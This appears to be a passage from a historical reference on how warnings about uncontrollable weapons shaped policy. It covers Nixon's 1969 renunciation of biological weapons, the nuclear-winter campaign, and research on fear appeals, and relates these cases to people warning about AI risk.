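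Their case was better than this isolation suggests. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy presented it to Kissinger and the other agencies on 30 October, as recorded in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). He said that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians and that the United States had to make some to test its defenses. He also warned that if the two superpowers ever agreed to strict limits on nuclear arms, the Soviet Union might still have a strong biological force that America could not match. He added that without on-site inspectors, the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether another country was producing these weapons. The CIA's representative agreed. He had no information about Soviet plans, and the agency knew of Soviet exercises with chemical weapons but none with biological ones.

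The program was also a cheap precaution for a government that knew so little about its rival. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the full National Security Council on 18 November that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but would take two or three years to reopen if the government closed it.

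Kissinger kept returning to whether anyone would use the weapons. When Vannoy suggested that Western Europe might be a place to use them, Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there could spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared. Kissinger also asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before they acquired nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could.

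At the same meeting, William Cargo of the State Department said verification would matter less if the United States limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen agreed that once the country had restricted itself unilaterally, it could argue for a treaty based on what it would gain from one. If the United States was giving up the weapons anyway, it would lose little by joining even a treaty it could not verify.

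### Meselson's quiet campaign

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been making a different argument inside the government for six years. In the summer of 1963, as a consultant to the new arms control agency, he visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Army's center for biological weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled asking about a roughly seven-story building with fake windows. A colonel told him that the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

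Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was the best reason not to make them. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked. The United States was one of the few countries that could afford a nuclear arsenal, so it had an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction expensive. If it developed a cheap one, it would be doing its poorer enemies' research for them.

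Meselson knew Kissinger well from Harvard, where they had worked in neighboring buildings. After Nixon's election they ran into each other at Boston's airport, and Kissinger asked him what he should do about biological weapons. Meselson offered to write him some papers. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists one of these, a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol dated September 1969, as "private circulation". Meselson says he never wrote an article calling biological weapons terrible and urging people to worry about them. He believed that press warnings could do more harm than good, because a reader who had never thought of acquiring such a weapon might find the idea interesting.

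Staying quiet was unusual for someone who wanted a government to take a danger seriously. The physicists of 1946 had taken their warning to the public in a paperback. Meselson could stay quiet because he knew the president's adviser, and he admits that most people, however distinguished, cannot reach the top of government so easily.

### The decision and the announcement

When the National Security Council met on 18 November, Nixon called biological and chemical warfare a difficult and unpleasant subject about which "we have little real knowledge." Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes. Wheeler began by defending the whole program. DuBridge then said that its value for retaliation was unclear and that scientists did not know how the diseases would spread. Wheeler later conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons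 than about chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal program aimed at defense. Laird said that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them. Kissinger remarked that the American agent meant only to incapacitate people was "lethal to anyone without two nurses."

Nixon wanted a positive public statement and said the public relations aspect was very important. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, delivered on 25 November, Nixon (1969) said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. The United States would therefore renounce it, confine itself to defensive research, dispose of its stocks, and support the principles of a treaty that Britain had proposed that summer. He said nothing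 about nuclear weapons making biological weapons unnecessary, or about how cheap biological weapons were.

The formal order was the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35. It let the Pentagon study offensive uses of disease where planning a defense required it. It also kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, and exempted tear gas and herbicides from the promise not to use chemical weapons first.

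The order did not settle what to do about toxins, which are poisons that living things make, such as the one that causes botulism. Chemists can synthesize some of them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to classify toxins as chemical weapons and keep them. Laird and Kissinger, according to Meselson, favored a compromise that would ban toxins from living organisms but allow identical ones made by chemists. The State Department wanted to give up both kinds. Meselson wrote another private paper, which borrowed a Washington Post editorial's point that a president who had renounced disease as a weapon would look foolish if he then accepted botulism. Nixon gave up all toxins in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to him and added, in cruder words, that nobody cared about toxins.

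### Which argument did the work

We can compare Nixon's public reason with what he decided about each kind of weapon.

| | Could it spread beyond the target? | Did the military want it? | What Nixon did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, and officials could not say how far | The Joint Chiefs did, but not strongly | Gave them up |
| Toxins | Only by drifting, since they do not multiply | The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option | Gave them up |
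| Nerve gas | Only by drifting | The Joint Chiefs and Laird did | Kept it for retaliation |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Only by drifting | Yes, troops were using them in Vietnam | Kept them |

The decisions follow the third column more closely than the second. Toxins are the best test of this, because they cannot start an epidemic and so the argument that biological weapons are uncontrollable hardly applies to them. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff had advised the government to decide about toxins based on their usefulness as chemical weapons and their contribution to security. He also noted, in a memorandum quoted with the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, that the United States was making them only for research. Nixon kept nerve gas, even though it had escaped from a test and killed livestock.

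The secret papers support this reading. On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon a list of the arguments for limiting the program to research. The first was that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled asking Nixon whether the United States should keep a few germs as a deterrent. Nixon answered that it would never use them, and that he would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against America.

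The private case still included doubts about whether anyone could control the weapons. Kissinger listed these doubts, and the staff had given them as one reason the weapons were of so little use. Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting the armed services in its products, because a commander who did not know how many people an agent would infect could not decide how many aircraft to send. The danger may also have impressed Nixon personally. Meselson gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and says Kissinger told him that Nixon read it and became interested in the subject. This is weak evidence, because Meselson was giving a secondhand account more than fifty years later.

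Meselson's own argument about cheap weapons is harder to trace. He thought it unanswerable, and officials clearly understood the point, since they agreed that countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones. But it does not appear among the arguments in Kissinger's memorandum. A president could hardly have used it in public, because he would have been telling poorer countries that a cheap weapon was available.

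Domestic politics also played a part. Nixon had several motives, according to *A Farewell to Germs*, Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, including his wish to be seen taking a step toward disarmament while the Vietnam War was making him unpopular. Tucker wrote in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Nixon ended the program just as it had finally achieved technical success after 25 years of effort. The decision was easy because his generals had little use for the weapons.

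The two-state model at the start of this reference shows why that mattered. The physicists of 1946 and 1949 had tried to make governments more afraid of catastrophe. Nixon's advisers concluded that W and L, the value of winning and the harm from losing, were both close to zero for a country with nuclear weapons. When L is that small, a state loses little by holding back, even if its rival races. Meselson supplied the remaining condition by arguing that America's own program would make the world more dangerous. A warning that a technology is uncontrollable is therefore much more likely to succeed when its owner has little use for it. People who warn about loss of control over AI face a harder task, because companies and armed forces already find AI useful.

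### A treaty without inspectors

The renunciation removed the main American objection to Britain's proposed treaty, but some doubts remained. The British draft provided for the UN to investigate complaints but not for routine inspections, and Kissinger had told Nixon in November 1969 that nobody was arguing for accepting it as it stood. The Soviet Union first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, then agreed in 1971 to deal with biological ones separately. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons and toxins, but lets them keep small amounts for protective and other peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold the veto that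 Bernard Baruch had tried to remove in 1946.

Meselson thinks such a treaty is still worth having. He credits a Soviet negotiator with the argument that a committee discussing a secret weapons program will include someone from the foreign ministry, who will ask what happens if other countries find out. Heads of state need to believe each other, so the risk of exposure counts against the program even without inspectors.

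Around 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to be a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines but secretly developed biological weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

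### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their program more carefully. Alibek joined the Soviet program only in 1975, so his account is better evidence of what its scientists believed than of what the leadership thought in 1969. It resembles Andrei Sakharov's view that Stalin would have seen an American halt to work on the hydrogen bomb as a trick or a sign of weakness.

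American intelligence may have fed this suspicion. The journalist David Wise described in *Cassidy's Run* (2000) how the FBI and the Army used a double agent, Sergeant Joseph Cassidy, to give the Soviets false information about American progress on nerve gas. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in *Polyakov's Run*, an article published the same year in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that American agencies had also used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was still secretly working on biological weapons despite Nixon's renunciation. In 1975, Senate investigators found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon ordered the government to destroy such stocks.

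Disbelief is probably only part of the explanation. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, long before the American renunciation. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how leading Soviet biologists promised the government new weapons from genetic engineering. These scientists also wanted money for a field that Stalin's favorite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had held back for decades. Soviet leaders could have believed Nixon completely and still seen a chance to get ahead, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. No published Soviet document settles how much weight Soviet leaders gave the double agents' reports.

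Alibek also wrote that the Soviet Union stockpiled tons of smallpox virus and kept developing it as a weapon after the disease had been eradicated. Smallpox spreads from person to person, while anthrax and tularemia, two of the main American agents, hardly ever do. Nixon's warning about global epidemics therefore applied more to the Soviet arsenal than to the one he was giving up, and the Soviet arsenal's builders knew the danger as well as he did.

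## The nuclear-winter campaign, from 1983 to the treaty banning nuclear weapons

Nixon had warned that biological weapons might start epidemics far beyond their targets. In 1983 a group of American scientists gave a similar warning about nuclear weapons. They calculated that smoke from cities burning in a large nuclear war would block so much sunlight that harvests would fail across the Northern Hemisphere. They called this effect nuclear winter. A country that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack would starve even if the enemy never fired back.

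The nuclear-winter warning was more purely a shared-threat message than any other warning of the Cold War. The physicists of 1946 had said that other countries would soon have the bomb, but a general could accept that and still plan to strike first. Ordinary deterrence also leaves him some hope of escaping retaliation, because it works only if the victim has weapons left to retaliate with. If the scientists were right about nuclear winter, the attacking country's own bombs would ruin it however well the attack went, and countries that had no part in the war would go hungry too.

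### Smoke, cold and a threshold

*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of nuclear winter to 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war could ignite extensive forest fires. Five American scientists then realized that burning cities would produce even more smoke. They were Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous from television, and their study became known as TTAPS, after their initials. Black soot high in the air absorbs sunlight and leaves the ground below dark and cold. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.

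In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay in the winter 1983–84 issue of Foreign Affairs, Sagan worked out what this meant for strategy. A drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn. Even a war that used less than 1 percent of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals could devastate the climate if all of it fell on cities. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 18,000 strategic warheads, which were those intended for each other's homelands.

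An attacker hoping to disarm the other side would have to hit more than a thousand missile silos, as well as bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts, with two or three warheads each. Sagan estimated that this would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. A convincing first strike would therefore come close to the threshold for nuclear winter or go well past it, and the attacker would win "a pyrrhic victory of ten days' duration" before the cold arrived.

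Sagan wanted the nuclear powers to cut their strategic arsenals by more than 90 percent, to below the threshold for nuclear winter. Because nobody knew exactly where that threshold lay, he advised staying under the lowest plausible figure. He thought that about a thousand warheads would still deter anyone, since governments had considered that many enough in the 1950s and 1960s.

Sagan also foresaw that armed forces might believe the finding but draw other conclusions from it. They could develop small, accurate warheads that started few fires because they burrowed into the ground before exploding. He called these "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon", because an attacker could use them to disarm its enemy without bringing nuclear winter on itself. A minor nuclear power might also build up its arsenal to the threshold for nuclear winter so that the great powers would take it seriously.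 He argued that both responses would make the world more dangerous.

### A warning to both capitals

Almost 100 scientists examined the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. Sagan then presented the findings to the public in "The Nuclear Winter", which appeared on 30 October in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. A two-day conference opened in Washington the next day, and Soviet scientists took part by satellite. Science published the TTAPS paper on 23 December. Newspaper readers were therefore warned about the end of civilization almost two months before most scientists could read the calculations, which made it easier for critics to call the work propaganda.

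Sagan was good at explaining the danger. On 20 November the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and followed it with a discussion. In the discussion, Sagan asked viewers to imagine two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one with 9,000 matches and the other with 7,000, each worried about who was ahead. His remarks are in the transcript of a documentary by Retro Report, a journalism organization. A short film he helped make went further and called human extinction "a real possibility".

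Soviet scientists took an active part in the campaign. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow ran the first three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter and also found severe cooling over land. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa, who presented a popular Soviet science program, explained the results on American television. He compared them with Lord Byron's poem "Darkness", written in 1816, when a volcanic eruption had made the summer unusually cold.

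Their participation mattered because the argument depended on both governments knowing about the danger. Sagan compared the arsenals to a doomsday machine, which deters only those who have heard of it. A Soviet general who knew nothing about nuclear winter might launch a first strike and kill everyone by mistake. Sagan began his essay by quoting the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Their report stayed secret for 25 years, so Moscow could not respond to it. In 1983, by contrast, each government could hear the warning from its own scientists and knew the other was hearing it too.

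### Washington accepts the finding and keeps its policy

Many American officials took the science seriously. In February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon, gave a briefing on the "atmospheric trauma" that smoke would cause, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington. A 1983 internal study at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had found that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C, as Portside (2024) reported from the archive's later findings.

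President Ronald Reagan discussed nuclear winter in an interview with the New York Times in February 1985. He said many reputable scientists believed that a nuclear war would have no victor "because we would wipe out the earth as we know it". He asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could cause the year without a summer.

A month later the Pentagon sent Congress its official answer. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger's report stressed the uncertainties but accepted that nuclear winter could happen. It concluded that the finding strengthened the case for the administration's existing policies of modernizing American forces to deter war and developing a defense against missiles. Reagan had announced the missile defense program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in March 1983, and critics called it Star Wars.

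Weinberger's reasoning had some logic to it. Nuclear winter makes using nuclear weapons disastrous, but a country can own them for decades without putting any smoke into the air. Someone who believes a strong arsenal prevents war will want one even more after learning that war would be worse than anyone had thought. A shield that stopped missiles before they reached cities would also prevent the fires. Representative Timothy Wirth, a Democrat from Colorado, drew the opposite conclusion from the same report and said the country should build fewer weapons.

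Sagan had already answered the argument for missile defense. Even by optimistic estimates, 5 to 30 percent of the attacking missiles would get through. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and only 5 percent arrived, 500 would still explode, the bottom of his threshold range. He also expected the other side to respond to a shield by building more missiles. His answer to the argument from deterrence was weaker. Smaller arsenals would make a catastrophe impossible, but if they also made war more likely, a government would have to weigh one danger against the other without guidance from climate science.

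Some analysts asked which superpower would suffer more. *Nuclear Winter*, a civil-defense study from the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, expected the consequences to "fall more heavily on the Soviet Union", which lay farther north and had less productive farms. It also noted that both superpowers held at least a year's reserve of food. A government that expects to survive a common danger better than its rival can still see that danger as a relative advantage.

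A study prepared for the Pentagon questioned existing plans more directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* reported in September 1985 that the study cast doubt on civil defense, strategy and the choice of targets. The study did not represent official policy. A spokesman for the federal civil-defense agency admitted that his colleagues had not yet examined the long-range implications.

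### Charges of propaganda

Edward Teller, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in the 1940s and was now the best-known scientist at Livermore, called Sagan a "propagandizer". According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Teller argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know whether the climate would cool, though he did not deny that it might. Others attacked the scientists' motives, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* called the prediction the latest episode in "the political misuse of science".

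A second accusation was that the theory served Moscow. An American technical report of 1984–85 was titled *Soviet exploitation of the nuclear winter hypothesis*. The Soviet government did have a reason to publicize the theory, since it wanted Western voters to reject new American missiles and SDI. It was also harassing independent peace activists at home. Readers who distrusted the source could therefore dismiss the warning as an attempt to disarm one side.

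The accusation was weak as a criticism of the science. Americans had done the first calculations, and scientists at an American weapons laboratory had privately obtained similar results. It was harder to say whether Soviet leaders themselves believed in nuclear winter. An American intelligence assessment of December 1984, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, described Soviet research in detail with help from a defector. The analysts knew what Soviet leaders said in public, but not what they thought in private.

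### What Gorbachev said

The nuclear-winter campaign had a direct route to Mikhail Gorbachev before he became the Soviet leader in March 1985. One of his close advisers was the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, whom Sagan had thanked for helping to organize independent Soviet checks of the TTAPS result. The American physicist Frank von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, recalled that he and his colleagues had worked with Velikhov in 1983 and 1984 without realizing that he belonged to Gorbachev's brain trust.

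Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him. In 1994 he told the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov that when he took control of the nuclear arsenal, he knew a thousandth of it could destroy all life on earth, and that he had read the report on nuclear winter. In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that American and Russian models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us". By then he had an interest in presenting his policy as a moral choice. But he had little reason to credit climate modelers falsely, and his adviser's work on the subject makes the claim plausible.

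Gorbachev and Reagan first met in Geneva in November 1985 and declared in a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". This was very close to the campaign's message, but both governments had reached that view before 1983. Reagan had used the same words in a radio address in April 1982 (von Hippel 2026, *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*). An essay on Gorbachev in Boston Review reports that the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had agreed on the principle since the 1970s.

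One of Reagan's advisers was nevertheless surprised that Gorbachev signed, and thought it a major reversal of Soviet policy. For years each side had believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, but neither was sure that the other believed it. The statement gave them some of the common knowledge that the simple two-state model requires, but did not settle how to act on that knowledge. At their next summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not accept limits on testing SDI in space.

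### Why the arsenals shrank

In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A treaty on strategic weapons followed in 1991. The combined American and Soviet (later Russian) stockpile fell from a peak of about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018. Robock and colleagues, who include one of the five TTAPS scientists, credit the nuclear-winter theory with helping to end the arms race. They reject the collapse of the Soviet Union as an explanation, because the arms race had ended before 1991.

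The historian Paul Rubinson (2014) argues more carefully in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* that nuclear winter influenced the American debate on nuclear weapons despite the quarrels over the science, and that it resonated on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Other historians had largely dismissed it as a political movement. Congress held several hearings on it, and the Pentagon had to answer publicly. All of this can be true even if no government gave up any warheads because of nuclear winter.

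There are several other explanations for the cuts:

- **The peace movement.** About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons, more than a year before Sagan's article. Large protests in Western Europe opposed new American missiles there.
- **The Soviet economy.** Gorbachev warned his colleagues in 1986 that they would lose another round of the arms race because the country was at the limit of its capabilities. He wanted the money for reform at home.
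- **Chernobyl.** The explosion at the Ukrainian nuclear power station in April 1986 contaminated large areas and led Soviet leaders to see disarmament as a moral duty.
- **The two leaders.** Gorbachev refused to press the button even in a training exercise. Reagan hoped to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

The dates suggest that the warnings about nuclear winter did not have a large effect in Washington. Reagan proposed eliminating the medium-range missiles in November 1981 and reducing strategic warheads by at least a third in May 1982, before the campaign began. The warnings could still have made him more eager to reach an agreement.

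The campaign may have had more effect in Moscow, where the important changes came after 1983. But according to the Boston Review essay, Gorbachev's plans for reform, and the new ideology they required, were far more decisive than anything else. Shortly after the Chernobyl reactor accident, Gorbachev told the visiting Richard Nixon that a weak country could detonate all its nuclear weapons on its own soil and slowly kill its adversary as well as itself. This resembles Sagan's reasoning, but Gorbachev seems to have drawn it from the accident.

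The negotiators settled on equal numbers for each side, as in earlier arms-control talks, and did not aim for Sagan's threshold. The 1991 treaty allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads. Under New START, the last of the series, the two countries still deployed about 3,400 between them, well above the 500 to 2,000 that Sagan considered dangerous. New START expired in February 2026.

American and Soviet scientists did more to make agreements possible by working on verification than by warning of nuclear winter. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three of those scientists, describes how an American environmental group set up earthquake detectors around a Soviet nuclear test site in July 1986 to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promise to stop testing. Velikhov later took American visitors to a disputed radar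 and a laser base, and arranged a demonstration of how to detect a warhead aboard a Soviet warship. Nuclear winter gave governments another reason to want limits, but the detectors and visits helped show that each side could check on the other, which a warning alone could not do.

Warnings about nuclear winter probably strengthened a belief that both leaders already held, and gave Gorbachev one more argument for a policy he wanted for several reasons. They are unlikely to have caused the cuts by themselves.

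### Nuclear autumn

The first TTAPS calculations treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds to spread the smoke and no oceans to warm the land. Sagan acknowledged in his essay that moving air might reduce the cooling by about 30 percent, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left out this correction to provide "a small margin of safety", and also left out some effects that could have made things worse.

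In summer 1986, the atmospheric scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in Foreign Affairs, the magazine that had printed Sagan's essay. Their three-dimensional model showed much milder and shorter cooling. Journalists called the result "nuclear autumn" or "nuclear fall". Thompson said nothing in the simulations made him think human extinction was a real possibility.

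The revision did little to weaken the campaign's main argument, that an attacker could not win a nuclear war, because even milder cooling could destroy the attacker's own harvest. In 1988 an American government study still projected severe disruption of food production and distribution. But Sagan had attracted attention with the possibility of extinction, the part of his case that depended most on the early models. When that part weakened, the rest looked weak too. Von Hippel told Retro Report that many people "went away with just the message that this was an exaggerated concern". Michael MacCracken, who had worked on the subject for the Department of Energy, thought the effects were serious enough that nobody had needed to hype them so much.

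Sagan's defenders can fairly reply that a cautious report on crop losses would have received far less attention in 1983, and that he presented the results as uncertain and invited other scientists to improve them. But Sagan himself had written that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims, and he and his colleagues published theirs before the better models were ready.

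### What scientists think now

Research revived in 2007 with computers that could simulate the whole depth of the atmosphere over more than a decade. Robock and colleagues found that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it higher, where it would stay for years. A war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere would bring freezing summers to much of the Northern Hemisphere. They also found that a war in which India and Pakistan dropped 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would produce about 5 million tons of soot and cool the world by more than 1°C, enough to damage harvests in distant countries.

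Scientists at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, disagreed in 2018. They calculated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would probably not affect the global climate, because too little soot would rise high enough. Supporters of the theory point to wildfires in Canada in 2017, which sent smoke as high as 23 kilometers, and it stayed there for more than eight months. But forests differ from modern cities, and nobody has measured how much soot a city of concrete and steel would release after a nuclear explosion.

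Congress asked for the independent assessment that the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee reviewed existing studies and did no modeling of its own. It found that a nuclear war could seriously disrupt the climate, ecosystems and food supplies, but it did not estimate how much damage any particular war would do. The largest uncertainties are what would burn, how much soot it would produce, and how farmers, markets and governments would respond. The committee also criticized earlier studies for assuming that countries had larger arsenals than they now have, or that they would use every weapon.

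According to Ross, scientists largely agree that the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but they disagree about whether that much would get there. University scientists usually think it would, while those at the weapons laboratories usually doubt it. Ross, who sides with the university scientists, thinks institutional interests have shaped the dispute. *Nuclear winter*, a RAND paper from the 1980s, predicted that further research would both confirm and contradict the original findings without necessarily resolving the issue. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

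Ross also quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, who told the committee in 2023 that the subject had implications for national security. He said the United States was open-minded and driven by science, but other nations were not, and he worried that fear of using nuclear weapons might affect one side more than the other. Officials can therefore see a warning about a common danger as risky, even when it is true, if they expect only their own country to listen.

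### The countries without the bomb

Sagan had also expected countries outside the conflict to take an interest. He wrote that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia might collapse without being bombed, and thought that pressure from such countries on the nuclear powers could be "at least marginally significant".

Thirty years later, campaigners used this idea. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, each attended by diplomats from more than 100 countries. Alan Robock and others presented the new research on harvests. He and his colleagues recall that many of the diplomats first learned there what a war on the other side of the world could do to their own people. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of activist groups, lobbied governments to act.

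In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and its director, Beatrice Fihn, described soot, darkness and famine in her acceptance lecture. The treaty took effect in January 2021. By June 2023, 92 countries had signed it and 68 had ratified it.

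No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Nearly all of them are modernizing or enlarging their arsenals, and they have encouraged their allies to ignore it. The countries that joined had no nuclear weapons to give up, so they could respond to the danger without losing an advantage. Nixon had been in a similar position with biological weapons, which his generals hardly wanted. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful to own, as earlier treaties did for chemical and biological weapons. If they are right, the warning will have worked indirectly, by persuading countries without nuclear weapons to pressure those that have them.

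### An experiment on public opinion

Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, tested whether learning about nuclear winter changes what people want their government to do. He surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter and then spent a minute looking at two graphics about its effects. Everyone read invented news stories in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. They then said whether they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

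The survey's headline result is that support for nuclear retaliation was 16 percent lower in the United States and 13 percent lower in Britain among people who had seen the graphics. These are relative changes, and the published counts give slightly larger ones of 17 and 14 percent. In absolute terms, support was only three or four percentage points lower.

| | Support without graphics | Support with graphics | Difference in percentage points | Relative fall |
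|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 3.6 | 17% |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 2.9 | 14% |
| American Democrats | 24.6% | 15.8% | 8.8 | 36% |
| British Conservatives | 33.3% | 22.3% | 11.0 | 33% |

Ingram describes the results as statistically significant at the 95 percent level. A standard two-sided test on the counts supports this if we combine the two countries, but not for either country alone. The larger effects among Democrats and Conservatives come from smaller groups, and a survey that compares many groups and answers is likely to produce some large differences by chance.

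Another problem is that the graphics showed both the people killed directly by the explosions and those who would starve afterward. Participants may therefore have turned against retaliation because of the direct deaths and not because of nuclear winter. Ingram asked them how much the risk of killing foreign civilians or causing a famine had affected their answers, but he did not publish the replies. A better test would show one group only the direct deaths and another group both.

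The survey suggests that a very short warning can slightly reduce support for a nuclear strike, but its participants heard no rebuttal. Governments that want to keep a weapon will usually answer such warnings, as Weinberger did in 1985, and an official reply might undo some or all of this small effect. Campaigners who measure only how people react to a warning may therefore overestimate what it will achieve.

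## Experiments on fear: when warnings lead to action and when to denial

People who warn about AGI disagree about whether fear moves an audience to act or makes it stop listening. Hundreds of experiments on frightening messages, which psychologists call fear appeals, offer some evidence. Most have tested whether such messages get people to stop smoking, use condoms or go for a cancer test, but they also include Ingram's survey, in which viewing two graphics for a minute slightly reduced support for a nuclear strike.

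### Two judgments

Kim Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages persuade people and others fail or backfire. In this model, the audience makes two judgments, one after the other.

People first judge how bad the harm would be and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message without considering the remedy. If it seems large, they become afraid and judge whether they can do anything about it. Witte calls this second judgment perceived efficacy and divides it into response efficacy (whether the action would work) and self-efficacy (whether they could carry it out).

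When people see a high threat and an effective remedy within reach, they try to control the danger, for example by booking a cancer test. When the threat is high but the remedy seems useless or out of reach, they try to control their fear instead. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* explains that they distance themselves emotionally from the risk or deny it. They may also become aggressive toward whoever gives the warning. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described this aggression in 1953, along with inattention and a tendency to forget or play down the threat.

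The model predicts that a more frightening message can do harm if it offers no remedy. A smoker who hears that cigarettes will kill him but doubts he can quit may decide that doctors are exaggerating.

### Whether fear backfires

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 separate samples, with 27,372 participants in all. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

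Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Messages worked better if they also told people that the remedy would work or that they could carry it out, but messages without such statements did no harm on average. This supports Witte's prediction to the extent that such statements make fear appeals more effective, but contradicts the stronger claim that fear appeals backfire without them.

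Effects varied widely around the average. In one experiment about bulimia, a frightening message had an effect of 1.40 with high efficacy and −0.60 with low efficacy, as the model predicts. But in another about exercise, the effect was 1.42 with no efficacy statement and −0.11 when the message assured people that they could do it. The groups had only 22 and 40 people, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

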